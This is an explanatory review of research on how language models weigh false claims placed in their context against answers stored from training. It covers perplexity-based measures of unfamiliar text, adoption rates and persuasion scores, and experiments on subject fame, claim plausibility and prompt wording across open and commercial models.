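# Unfamiliar Inputs and Trust in Language Models: How Training Data Affects the Weight Given to Injected Information

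## What counts as unfamiliar text, and how a model's trust in it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. In most chatbots, search assistants and coding tools, the model reads material from somebody else before it answers, such as a user's message, a web page or a company's files. Sometimes that material contradicts what the model learned in training. One example is the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" The model can answer "Warsaw", as it would without the first sentence, or "London". Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, ran 62,992 prompts of this kind on Pythia and GPT-2, two families of small open models, and researchers still reuse the design.

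A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, developers feed the model a very large body of text and adjust the weights slightly so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. Post-training then uses example conversations and rewards for good answers to turn the model into an assistant. The training cutoff is the date after which little or nothing in the training data was written.

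If "the capital of Poland is Warsaw" occurs often enough in the training text, the weights alone make "Warsaw" the likely continuation. This is the model's stored answer, the one it gives with no help. Papers call the underlying knowledge "parametric". The context is everything the model reads before it answers. It may include injected text, which a user, a search tool or a developer has placed there. A factual statement in the injected text is an injected claim, and a conflict occurs when that claim contradicts the stored answer. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, distinguishes this from a clash inside the weights, which arises when the training texts disagree with one another and makes the stored answer unstable.

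A model should not always favour its memory or always favour the context. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give a football example in *Memory vs. Context?*. Argentina were the men's world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model with an earlier cutoff needs the context to name the current champions correctly. But a false sentence that somebody planted on a web page can contradict the model's memory in the same way. This report therefore uses "trust" neutrally, to mean the weight that injected text has in a model's answer, as shown by the model's behaviour. The word implies nothing about experience or intention.

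### Text from outside the training distribution

In machine learning, inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard definition, which treats the training data as draws from a probability distribution P. An input x is out-of-distribution if P(x) < ε, where ε is a small threshold. This works fairly well for a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs, since a photograph of a lorry is clearly outside the distribution.

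For a language model it works badly. Hofmann and colleagues name some of the reasons: companies keep the training data secret, the data is so broad that outside examples are hard to find, and training runs through several phases, so it is unclear which distribution P should be. (A polite exchange between a user and an assistant may be rare in the pre-training text and typical of the post-training text.)

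Using a fixed probability threshold, ε, also causes errors when texts differ in length. A language model gives every text some probability, but the probability of any long text is tiny. An ordinary passage of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Ten tokens of near-gibberish, each with a probability of one in a thousand, have a slightly higher total of 10⁻³⁰. Any ε that classes the near-gibberish as unfamiliar therefore classes the ordinary passage as unfamiliar too.

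One solution is to compare two models. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) starts from the observation that coherent language is a very small part of what random typing could produce. Its test divides the probability that a general model gives a text by the probability from a model with extra training on one domain, or the reverse. The ratio shows whether the text is more typical of that domain than of language in general, which is a narrower question than whether it resembles the training data. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) explicitly defines out-of-distribution as different from a chosen reference set, such as non-toxic messages, so a toxic message counts as outside however many toxic messages were in the pre-training data. The term therefore means little unless the writer specifies how a text differs from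 the data.

Researchers can separate familiar from unfamiliar text cleanly in two ways. The first is to check whether a passage appears in an open training corpus. *LMD3* (2024) counts a passage as in-distribution if it comes directly from the Pile, the open collection on which the Pythia models trained, and counts everything else as out-of-distribution. This test is exact, but it classes even an ordinary question as out-of-distribution if it isn't in the Pile. The second way is to control the whole training set. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a small model trained only on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4, and then adds typing errors, which the stories should almost never contain. Neither method is available to outsiders studying a commercial model.

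*LUNA* (2023), a framework for testing language models, counts both a change in the inputs and a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs as distribution shift. This distinction matters for conflicts because a sentence can be ordinary English and still assert an odd relation, as in "The capital of Poland is London."

### Perplexity

With the corpus out of reach, most researchers fall back on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, give the usual formula for a text of N tokens u₁ … u_N:

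PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | the tokens before uᵢ) )

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each token. It is calculated by averaging the logarithms of those probabilities, changing the sign and exponentiating. A perplexity of 2 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step.

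Suppose a model has read "The capital of Poland" and assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.625 and 0.5 to the next three tokens, "is", "Warsaw" and a full stop. The product of these probabilities is 0.125, its cube root is 0.5, and the perplexity, which is the reciprocal of the cube root, is 2. If "London" replaces "Warsaw" with a probability of 0.000625 and the other two probabilities stay the same, the product falls to 0.000125, the cube root falls to 0.05, and the perplexity rises to 20.

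Perplexity tracks the training data to some extent. Haller and colleagues could check this because the developers of the OLMo models publish their training corpus. They made altered versions of a set of simple true and false statements, with changes such as typing errors, stray punctuation and inverted word order, and counted how often the six-token sequences in each version occurred in the corpus. Versions with higher counts had lower perplexity. The correlation was fairly strong, at −0.69, but it is based on only about a dozen versions of one dataset.

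High perplexity is thus fair evidence that a text is unusual, but it does not show what is unusual about it. In the Warsaw example, perplexity rose tenfold when only the claim changed. A garbled sentence with a true claim could produce the same perplexity.

Low perplexity is even weaker evidence. One reason is that perplexity averages over all the tokens, so a document can contain a very improbable claim and still look normal. If the three tokens about London sit in a 100-token passage whose perplexity was 2, the substitution raises it only to about 2.14, provided the later tokens stay as predictable as before. Text can also be predictable for reasons unrelated to the training data. A newly invented serial number, for example, becomes easy to predict once a page has repeated it forty times.

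In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove the point about averaging for a broad class of models. If such a model can copy some arbitrarily long string of bits correctly and with near-certainty, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly while its perplexity on them approaches the lowest possible value. They also tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on a long row of 0s and the same row ending in a 1. As the rows grew longer, their perplexities converged, and the probability that the model would reproduce the final 1 collapsed.

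Some unusual forms of text barely change perplexity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* includes translations of its statements into French and Spanish. Perplexity did not measurably rise, but the internal patterns that separate true statements from false ones in Llama 3.1 8B broke down more than the change in perplexity would predict. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) measured detailed answers written without commas or without the word "the", and found perplexities only 1.15 times (Llama) and 1.51 times (Mistral) those of normal answers. The paper concludes that such prose is not really out-of-distribution. But long stretches of English without "the" must be rare in any corpus, so perplexity may not capture this kind of rarity.

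Perplexity can even rank unfamiliar text as more familiar than text like the training data. Hofmann and colleagues tested detectors on a model trained to summarise BBC news. They scored them by AUROC, the chance that a random text from outside the training domain gets a higher score than a random one from inside it, so 50% is no better than chance. The perplexity of the model's summaries reached 83% on Reddit posts but only 42% on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. More elaborate detectors can also mislead. Saghir found that one based on a model's internal states separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 92% on Qwen3-0.6B, but this fell to 53% when the messages were of similar length, because the detector had mostly picked up length.

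### Three kinds of familiarity

People might call a text unfamiliar because of its subject, its claim or its form, and a model could treat each case differently. "The capital of Poland is London" makes an absurd claim about a well-known subject in an ordinary form. "The capital of Palau is Koror" makes a plausible claim about a little-known subject (Koror was the capital until 2006). "polnd capitol = warsaw!!1" makes a true claim about a well-known subject in an odd form.

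**Subject familiarity** is how often a person, place or thing appeared in training. The direct proxy is a count of how often its name appears in the training corpus. Yu and colleagues searched the 210 million documents of the Pile for country and city names, and found that the models kept the stored answer more often for countries with high counts. GPT-2's training data is closed, so for that model the same counts were only an approximation. Name counts also combine different things that share a name, such as the country of Georgia and the American state. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, counted how often a name and its answer appeared within 50 words of each other. This is closer to measuring how often the fact itself appeared, but they still list noise in the counts as a limitation. Where no corpus is available, researchers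 use general word frequency. Fouilhé and colleagues did this to treat open and closed models alike, and they warn that their frequency list, built from web pages, Wikipedia and news, may differ from a given model's training data.

**Claim plausibility** is how probable the injected claim is, given what the model learned in training. The natural proxy is answer probability, which is the probability the model gives the claim's answer when asked the question without the injected text. One weakness of this proxy is that an answer can be written in many ways ("Warsaw", "Warszawa", "the city of Warsaw"), which splits its probability. Researchers also often measure only the first token to save computing time, as Du and colleagues did, which may make "New York" and "New Delhi" look identical.

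**Familiarity of form** is how closely the injected text's wording, genre, source or language matches what is typical in the training data. Perplexity is the usual proxy, with the defects described above. It also does not show when a word has kept its spelling but changed its use. For example, the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) mentions words of abuse that become slang for something good.

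Two popular shortcuts do not belong to any single kind. The first is to invent a subject, although an invented name can still appear in the training data. Du and colleagues had GPT-4 make up people such as "Udo König", and then had to remove the names that did appear there. Even a new name is made of familiar parts. "Udo König" suggests a German man, and so a likely language and nationality. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) invents 2,000 pairs of countries and capitals, and in one version forms each capital by adding a suffix to a stem from the model's vocabulary, so the parts of the new name appeared many times in training.

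The second shortcut is to use events from after the training cutoff. The fact is absent from the weights, but nearly everything around it is familiar. The training data of a model with a 2025 cutoff doesn't include Spain winning the 2026 World Cup, but it includes a great deal about Spain, finals and how newspapers report them. Cutoff dates are also approximate, and a model may treat a date after its cutoff as a mistake.

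### Measuring trust

The basic measure is the adoption rate, the share of conflicts in which the model gives the injected answer. Researchers first ask the model each question with no injected text and record its stored answer. They then ask again with a claim in the context that contradicts the stored answer, and count how often the model gives the injected answer instead. If it does so in 300 of 1,000 conflicts, the adoption rate is 30%.

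Results can be misleading if researchers skip the first step, checking whether the model knows the answer without conflicting context. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models, from the old GPT-2 and Pythia to the more recent Qwen3 and Ministral-3. In that check, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named a book's author correctly in 0% of cases. When such a model repeats a false author from its context, it has no stored answer to override. On capitals and official languages, models of 1.4 billion parameters and up recalled at least 85% of the answers, so false context on those questions usually does conflict with a stored answer.

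One way to count a model's answers is to let it write up to ten tokens and search them for the stored or injected answer. Another is to compare the probabilities of the two answers directly, which is cleaner but requires access to the model's probabilities. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, the two methods agreed almost perfectly on how often models gave the stored answer (a correlation of 0.98) but less well on how often they gave the injected one (0.73), mainly because a model that writes freely sometimes gives a third answer. Because of these third answers, the adoption rate and the "memorisation ratio" used in other papers (the share of conflicts in which the model keeps its stored answer) may not add up to 100%.

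An adoption rate registers only changes of answer. Suppose that the injected sentence lowers "Warsaw" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises "London" from 0.1 to 0.4. The context has had a large effect, but the model's top answer is still "Warsaw" and the case counts as no adoption. Du and colleagues propose a finer measure, the persuasion score of a context:

ψ = Σ P(answer | context, question) · log [ P(answer | context, question) / P(answer | question) ]

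The sum runs over all possible answers, and the score is zero when the context changes nothing. In the example it is 0.6 · log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. Averaging the score over many contexts gives a subject's susceptibility, which measures how easily contexts in general shift the answers about it. The scale is finer, but it doesn't show the direction of the shift. A sentence that raised "Warsaw" from 0.9 to 0.99 would also get a positive score, about 0.07, although it moved the model away from London.

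Any measure of trust depends on the prompt as much as on the model. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence fixed and varied the wording of the question. Qwen3-14B gave the stored answer in 0.0% of cases with the plain form "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", but in 95.0% when the prompt ended in "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The prompts lacked the formatting of a chat product, and the ten-token limit left reasoning models no room to work through the question, so neither figure predicts how a deployed assistant would respond. Augenstein also warns that outright conflicts are rare in passages that search tools actually retrieve, and her group found that artificial datasets exaggerate their effect.

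### An ideal reader as a yardstick

Whether an adoption rate is high or low depends on what a sensible reader would do with the same sentence. Probability theory provides a standard for how such a reader would respond, but it does not describe what a model computes.

Before the reader sees the injected text, the stored answer has probability p and the injected answer has probability q. With probability r, the source is reliable and names the true answer. Otherwise, it names one of n possible answers at random.

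If the injected answer is true, the source will name it with probability r + (1−r)/n, where the second term covers an unreliable source that happens to guess right. If the stored answer is true, the source will name the injected one only by a wrong guess, with probability (1−r)/n. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds, q/p, by the ratio of these two:

odds for the injected answer = q(r + (1−r)/n) / (p(1−r)/n)

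With r = 0.95 and n = 100, the ratio is 0.9505 to 0.0005, so one sentence from this source multiplies the odds of its claim by about 1,900. The reader switches to the injected answer when the resulting odds exceed 1.

| Case | p | q | r | Odds for the injected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known subject, unlikely claim | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| The same, with a claim ten times less likely | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
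| Little-known subject | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 19 |
| Well-known subject, doubtful source | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

Subject familiarity mainly affects p. When the subject is obscure, no stored answer is very probable, so the odds for the injected answer rise. Claim plausibility affects q, and an implausible claim lowers the odds. Familiarity of form affects r to the extent that wording and source indicate how reliable a text is. A misspelt forum post and a table from a specialist database may be equally rare in the training data, but only the forum post gives grounds for doubt. Less familiar text can therefore deserve more trust or less, and an experiment that changes two of these quantities at once may show no effect because the changes cancel out.

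An improbable claim also makes its source less credible. In the second row of the table, the reader who began with 95% confidence in the source should end with about 16%, because a source that guesses wildly is more likely to produce the sentence than a reliable one is. The reader should then give less weight to everything else in the document.

Assuming that errors are random overstates how much the source should be trusted, because real mistakes cluster. For example, many people who get a capital wrong name the country's largest city. If an unreliable source would give the injected answer half the time, the multiplier falls from about 1,900 to 39, and the odds in the first row drop from 2.1 to about 0.04.

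A language model learned to predict text, including plenty of fiction, jokes and exam questions with false premises, in which "London" really is the next word. Its weights may therefore not contain anything that corresponds to r. The effect of "Of course" on Qwen3-14B clearly departs from the yardstick, since the phrasing of a question is not evidence about Poland and would not change the ideal reader's odds.

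## How well the model already knows the subject

A fact that appears often in the training text should be harder for the context to override than one that appears rarely. A model trained on thousands of repetitions of "the capital of Poland is Warsaw" assigns almost no probability to other cities. For a small island state, it may assign the capital only modestly more probability than the alternatives, so a single contrary sentence in the context could change its answer.

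For an ideal reader, the size of this effect follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that the stored answer has probability p, that 100 other answers share the rest equally, and that the source is a good one (r = 0.95 and n = 100, as before). Each rival answer then has probability q = (1 − p)/100, and

odds for the injected answer ≈ 19 × (1 − p)/p

The odds are 171 when p is 0.1, 2.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.19 when p is 0.99. The reader accepts the injected claim whenever p is below 0.95 and rejects it above that. The final answer is the same whether the reader barely knows the subject or knows it fairly well, and changes only when the reader is nearly certain. An experiment can therefore miss the effect if all its subjects lie on the same side of the threshold.

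### Countries and capitals

Yu and colleagues paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others, which let them separate the effect of the country's name from that of the false city's. They sorted the countries into ten groups by how often each name occurs in the Pile, and counted the answers in each group. Overall, Pythia-1.4B gave the stored answer to 43% of the prompts, the injected answer to 26%, and neither to the rest. It gave the stored answer more often, and the injected answer less often, when the country's name was more common in the Pile.

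Larger models gave the stored answer more often. In the Pythia series, tested up to 2.8 billion parameters, this change appeared first for the countries mentioned most often in the training data, then for rarer ones as model size increased.

The model was also less likely to adopt an injected city that appeared more often in the Pile. It kept its stored answer more often when the injected city was Beijing than when it was Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. This doesn't fit the simple idea that models give more weight to familiar content. A likely explanation is that Beijing is so strongly associated with China in the training text that the model assigns a very low probability to "The capital of Poland is Beijing", while Palikir has few associations with anywhere. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

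### Real and invented subjects

Another approach is to compare subjects from a model's training data with invented ones. Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as a country's official language, from YAGO, a public database of facts. For each relation, they collected 50 real subjects and 50 that GPT-4 invented. They also wrote 600 short context sentences per relation, some plain, some beginning with "Definitely" and some containing "not".

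A question's susceptibility, χ, is the average persuasion score, ψ, with each context weighted by its probability:

χ(question) = Σ P(context) · ψ(context, question)

A model asked for Poland's capital might give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 with no context, 0.95 after a sentence naming Warsaw as the capital, and 0.85 after one naming London, with "London" taking the remainder each time. If the two contexts are equally probable, their persuasion scores are 0.017 and 0.012, and the susceptibility is about 0.014. For an invented country, the model might start with 0.5 for each of two cities and move to 0.9 for whichever one the context names. Both persuasion scores are then 0.37, so the susceptibility is also 0.37, about 25 times Poland's.

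On Pythia-6.9B, real subjects had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones in 73 of the 122 relations for open questions ("What is the capital of ...?") and in 61 for yes-or-no questions. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference, and the gap generally widened with model size. Du and colleagues suggest that in the remaining relations the model may have learned little about the real subjects too, and they found a small correlation that supports this.

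Subjects that occurred more often near their answers in the Pile tended to have lower susceptibility, but the rank correlation was only −0.23. Frequent pairs rarely had high scores, but rare pairs had scores of every size, so the context may or may not change the answer when the count is low.

The scores measure how far a context shifts the model's answer probabilities, not whether the model adopts the injected answer, so a change of answer can score very low. If a sentence lowers the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.51 to 0.49 and raises that of "London" from 0.49 to 0.51, the model's top answer changes, but the persuasion score is only 0.0008. Du and colleagues tested whether contexts that led Pythia-6.9B to give the injected answer had higher scores than those that did not. The scores were significantly higher for 59% of the open queries but only 34% of the yes-or-no ones.

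The choice of contexts also matters. Each subject appeared in only 6 of the 600 sentences for its relation, so the average mostly reflects how much sentences about *other* subjects affect the answer. An invented country may score highly because any mention of a city makes the model more likely to answer with that city, which is not quite the same as changing its answer when a sentence contradicts it.

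### The 2026 replication

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment and added newer and larger models. Their 31 models were seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, eleven Qwen3 models from Alibaba with up to 32 billion parameters, and nine Ministral-3 models from the French company Mistral. After dropping false capitals that could count as correct, they had 47,299 prompts about 218 countries.

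A model counted as supporting the frequency effect if it met two conditions. The rank correlation between a country's word frequency and the share of stored answers had to be at least 0.3, and that share had to be at least 5 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Of the 31 models, 17 met both conditions.

| Model | Stored answers, rarest tenth of countries | Stored answers, most frequent tenth | Rank correlation |
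|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.8% | 54.7% | 0.64 |
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6% | 93.4% | −0.04 |

The effect is strongest in Pythia, where six of seven models met both conditions, and in the Qwen3 models that had only pre-training, where four of five did. Two of the six post-trained Qwen3 models met both. According to the paper's text, most Ministral models follow the pattern, but only three of the nine met both conditions.

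All nine Ministral models kept the stored answer more often for the most frequent countries than for the rarest, though in some of them nearly all of the increase occurs among the rarest countries. Ministral-3 Instruct 8B kept the stored answer in 61% of conflicts for the rarest tenth of countries and 94% for the next tenth, with no further increase at higher frequencies. The 61% may be low partly because the model hasn't learned some of the capitals. That doesn't explain the Pythia-12B results well, because Pythia-12B has learned most of the capitals and its share of stored answers still rises through all ten groups.

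### Why the effect disappears in some models

Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat results in the large Qwen3 models. One is that these models have learned the facts too well to show a frequency effect. Qwen3 reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, so even the rarest country may have appeared often enough for the models to learn its capital firmly. The frequency effect would then be a sign of half-learned facts. The other is that the word-frequency list doesn't match Qwen3's undisclosed training data and so hides a real effect.

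The second reading is hard to reconcile with the results for the smaller Qwen3 models. They reportedly trained on the same number of tokens, and presumably on much the same text, yet the same list predicts their behaviour well, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.72 for the four pre-trained models up to 8 billion parameters. Public measures of fame also generally seem to be reasonable stand-ins for how often a model saw a subject in training. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for the OLMo models, how often a subject appears in the pre-training data correlates strongly with its popularity on Wikipedia.

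The first reading explains why the results are flat, but not why they are low. If Qwen3-14B had stored every capital firmly and its answers depended on that strength, it should usually keep the stored answer, as Ministral-3 Instruct 14B does. It kept that answer in only 0.3% to 2.4% of conflicts, depending on the group, which is so low that a frequency effect could hardly show. Qwen3-Base-14B is a better counterexample, because it kept the stored answer in 21% to 32% of conflicts with no upward trend.

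Some evidence suggests that obscure subjects are no longer so unfamiliar to newer commercial models. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on public figures ranked by page views. The models claimed to recognise 89%, 99% and 99% of the names in the least-viewed third, close to their rates for the most-viewed third. But they also claimed to recognise 5%, 20% and 15% of synthetic names, so some of their claimed recognition is false.

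Identifying a person also takes less knowledge than recalling details about them. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared subjects at three levels of popularity, measured by the number of statements about each on Wikidata, a public database. GPT-5.4's recall of facts was 0.34 at the low and middle levels and 0.47 at the top, while Llama 4 Scout's was about 0.09 at every level. Fouilhé and colleagues ran the frequency test only on capitals, which are among the first things people write about a country. Models may know capitals so well that a country's fame makes no difference, while fame still matters for more obscure facts.

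### Model size and post-training

Fouilhé and colleagues tested the effect of model size on capitals and five more relations: athletes and their sports, books and authors, companies and their headquarters, companies and founders, and countries and official languages. Larger models gave the stored answer more often in all six. The rank correlation between model size and the share of stored answers was about 0.8 for sports, authors, headquarters and founders, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for languages.

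Much of the stronger correlation probably comes from larger models knowing more, since the small ones could not name the books' authors. Capitals and languages are a fairer test of whether size makes a stored answer harder to displace, because all but the smallest models know them well. The correlation there is weaker and varies by model family. Among the post-trained Qwen3 models, it is only 0.14 for capitals.

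Post-training greatly changed how often models gave the stored answer, but the direction varied. On capitals, the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 (trained to follow instructions) gave the stored answer 41 points more often than the matching pre-trained models, while the Reasoning versions gave it 14 points less often. In Qwen3, post-training lowered the share by 10 points. On book authors, the two 8-billion-parameter models moved in opposite directions by about 60 points each. A single figure for how often "large models" give the stored answer would hide most of this variation.

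### The rest of the prompt

The text around a false claim can affect a model's answer as much as the fame of the claim's subject. ParaConflict, the dataset that Fouilhé and colleagues used, includes fluent passages of about 120 tokens that elaborate each false claim. When such a passage replaced a single sentence stating the claim, all 31 models gave the injected answer more often. The median increase was 19 percentage points, and Qwen3-Base-8B's share of injected answers rose from 39% to 97%.

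A passage could have this effect because it supplies something like evidence, or merely because it is long. The paper tests this by keeping the single false sentence and inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between it and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this irrelevant text raised the share of injected answers from 29% to 93%. The share was only 41% when the irrelevant text came first and the false sentence came immediately before the question. Most of the increase in this model therefore depended on placing the text between the false sentence and the question, and the paper doesn't establish why.

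The result did not hold outside Pythia. The same filler raised the share by 23 points in one Ministral model and lowered it by 39 in another, and many Qwen3 models also moved towards the stored answer. Irrelevant prose therefore does not help consistently across these models, as a coherent passage does.

Two further tests on Pythia suggest that apparent trust can be little more than copying. In the first, stating the false claim twice instead of once raised the share of injected answers to 85–97% in every size of model. The second changed the claim to a denial, such as "The capital of Poland is not London." Pythia-160M still gave the denied city a higher probability than the true capital in 97% of cases, while Pythia-12B did so in 9%, down from 51% when the sentence asserted that the city was the capital.

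The wording of the question had the largest effect. Across the full set of models, it changed the share of stored answers by up to 95 percentage points, the difference between the plain question and the "Of course" ending in Qwen3-14B. The paper's body gives this figure, but its abstract gives 80, which matches only a separate test on Pythia. By comparison, the widest gap in any model between the rarest and most frequent tenth of countries was 64 points.

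This also weakens the evidence that frequency no longer matters in the large Qwen3 models, because the frequency test used only the plain question. When the prompt ends in "The capital of Poland is", Qwen3-14B gives the stored answer in 71% of cases, so an effect of frequency would be easier to detect with that ending.

### Real documents that correct a wrong answer

Planted falsehoods are convenient for experiments, but companies usually connect a model to a search tool to correct what it has wrong or out of date. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested that case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They asked each model questions from six public datasets without any context and discarded the questions it answered correctly. Each remaining question had a real passage that contained the true answer, and they also removed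 cases where the model's answer was vague or otherwise compatible with that passage. Then they asked the questions that were left again, this time with the passage.

Models rarely repeated their wrong stored answers. The rate for Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B ranged from 0.1% to 6.2%, depending on the dataset. Llama 2 70B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.5%, with a high of 12% on one set of trivia questions. An earlier experiment that swapped false names into passages had found rates of up to 75%.

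The models did not always answer correctly in the other cases. Llama 2 7B gave the right answer 77% of the time on average, and about 21% of its answers changed to something else that was scored as wrong. Scoring problems may account for many of these. When Kortukov and colleagues read 100 such answers from Mixtral, 42 had the wrong format, 10 were acceptable alternatives, and 13 were correct where the dataset was wrong.

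Models repeated their stored answer more often when it also appeared in the passage. For example, one question was who the main performer was at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show. The model's stored answer was Beyoncé, and the passage named Coldplay as the headline act and Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama 2 7B, including the stored answer in the passage raised the chance that the model would repeat it by 4 to 11 percentage points.

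An intervention supports a causal link. On one dataset, adding the model's stored answer below the passage, after the words "Unrelated text", raised the rate at which Llama 2 7B kept its mistake from 1.4% to 12.5%. Real pages could easily have the same effect, because an article about a current office-holder usually names the previous ones. For questions whose answers change over time, the models' stored answers appeared on 23% to 33% of the source pages.

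These low rates are consistent with the frequency effect. The experiment keeps only the questions that a model gets wrong, which excludes most of the facts it has learned best. Many of the wrong answers are probably guesses with little training text behind them, and an ideal reader would give those up easily. A popular misconception that appeared thousands of times in the training data would be a harder test, but the study does not separate misconceptions from guesses. It also changes two things at once compared with the capitals experiments, since its documents are real and its stored answers are wrong.

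### Commercial models in 2026

The most direct test on recent commercial models comes from a single independent researcher. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) divided 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset largely about films, books and other creative works, into three equal groups by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. The most obscure subjects had 27 to 373 views, and the best known had 2,893 to 492,490.

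In one condition, the model read a false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", and then the question. In another, the conversation showed the model's own earlier answer as its previous reply before the false sentence. The table shows the share of questions on which each model gave the injected answer.

| Model | False sentence alone: obscure | False sentence alone: well known | After its own answer: obscure | After its own answer: well known |
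|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

With the false sentence alone, four of the five models adopted it almost every time, however well known the subject was. Llama 4 Maverick was the exception. Once the model's own answer stood in the conversation, popularity made a difference of more than 20 points in every model except Gemini. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known subjects, but its results assign that figure to obscure ones.)

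The near-total adoption in the first condition may reflect how these models interpret the task more than what they know. When Jeripity Venkata told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, Claude's adoption rate fell to 12% for obscure subjects and zero for well-known ones. DeepSeek's was still 76% for obscure subjects and 39% for well-known ones. Each of these groups had only 33 or 34 questions, so Claude's 12% is four answers. In a follow-up, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) told eight model configurations, some with step-by-step reasoning, to answer only from the document. They gave the injected answer 95% to 99% of the time, so a subject's popularity could make very little difference under that instruction.

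It isn't certain that the earlier answer makes the popularity effect appear. In the two-stage version, the user's message also began "New source disagrees", which warned the model of a conflict. When the user reported the model's earlier answer without that phrase, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini were above 90% in every group. The experiment changed both the form of the conversation and the warning, so either could be responsible.

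Popularity is only a rough guide to whether a model knows a particular fact. Without any context, the five models answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the answers they later abandoned were already wrong. In the version where the user reported the earlier answer, Llama adopted the false claim in 83% of cases when its own answer had been wrong and in 57% when it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

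Jeripity Venkata drew the false answers at random from answers of the same type, and some were absurd. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, an American senator. Llama's popularity effect in the two-stage test was weaker, but still present, without all 60 questions on which it had rejected the false sentence on its own. Even so, the effect of a subject's fame may partly be an effect of the claim's implausibility, because a model trained on a great deal of text about Rand Paul has more grounds for treating such a claim as improbable.

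## How plausible the injected claim is

Some false claims are more plausible than others. The claim that the Second World War ended in 1946 is wrong by a year, while the claim that it ended in 1790 is wrong by a century and a half. The ideal reader described earlier should adopt the second claim less often. Experiments that pick false answers at random mix plausible claims with absurd ones, so they cannot easily show whether language models also adopt absurd claims less often. Deliberately varying the size of the error would test this better.

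### Altering an answer by degrees

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) built a dataset for this purpose, with over 1,200 questions in six domains: maximum drug doses, Olympic records, figures from news stories, years, personal names and place names. Each question comes with a real passage that contains the answer. They altered the answer by varying amounts. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. For names and places, they had a language model write a slight, a significant and a comical variant. "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

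Six models answered each question without the passage, then again with the passage and an instruction to use it. The first three columns of figures below cover conflicts in which the stored answer was right and the passage was wrong. The last column covers conflicts in which only the passage was right.

| Model | Adopted the false answer | Kept the correct stored answer | Gave another answer | Adopted the true answer when its own was wrong |
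|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 84.1% |

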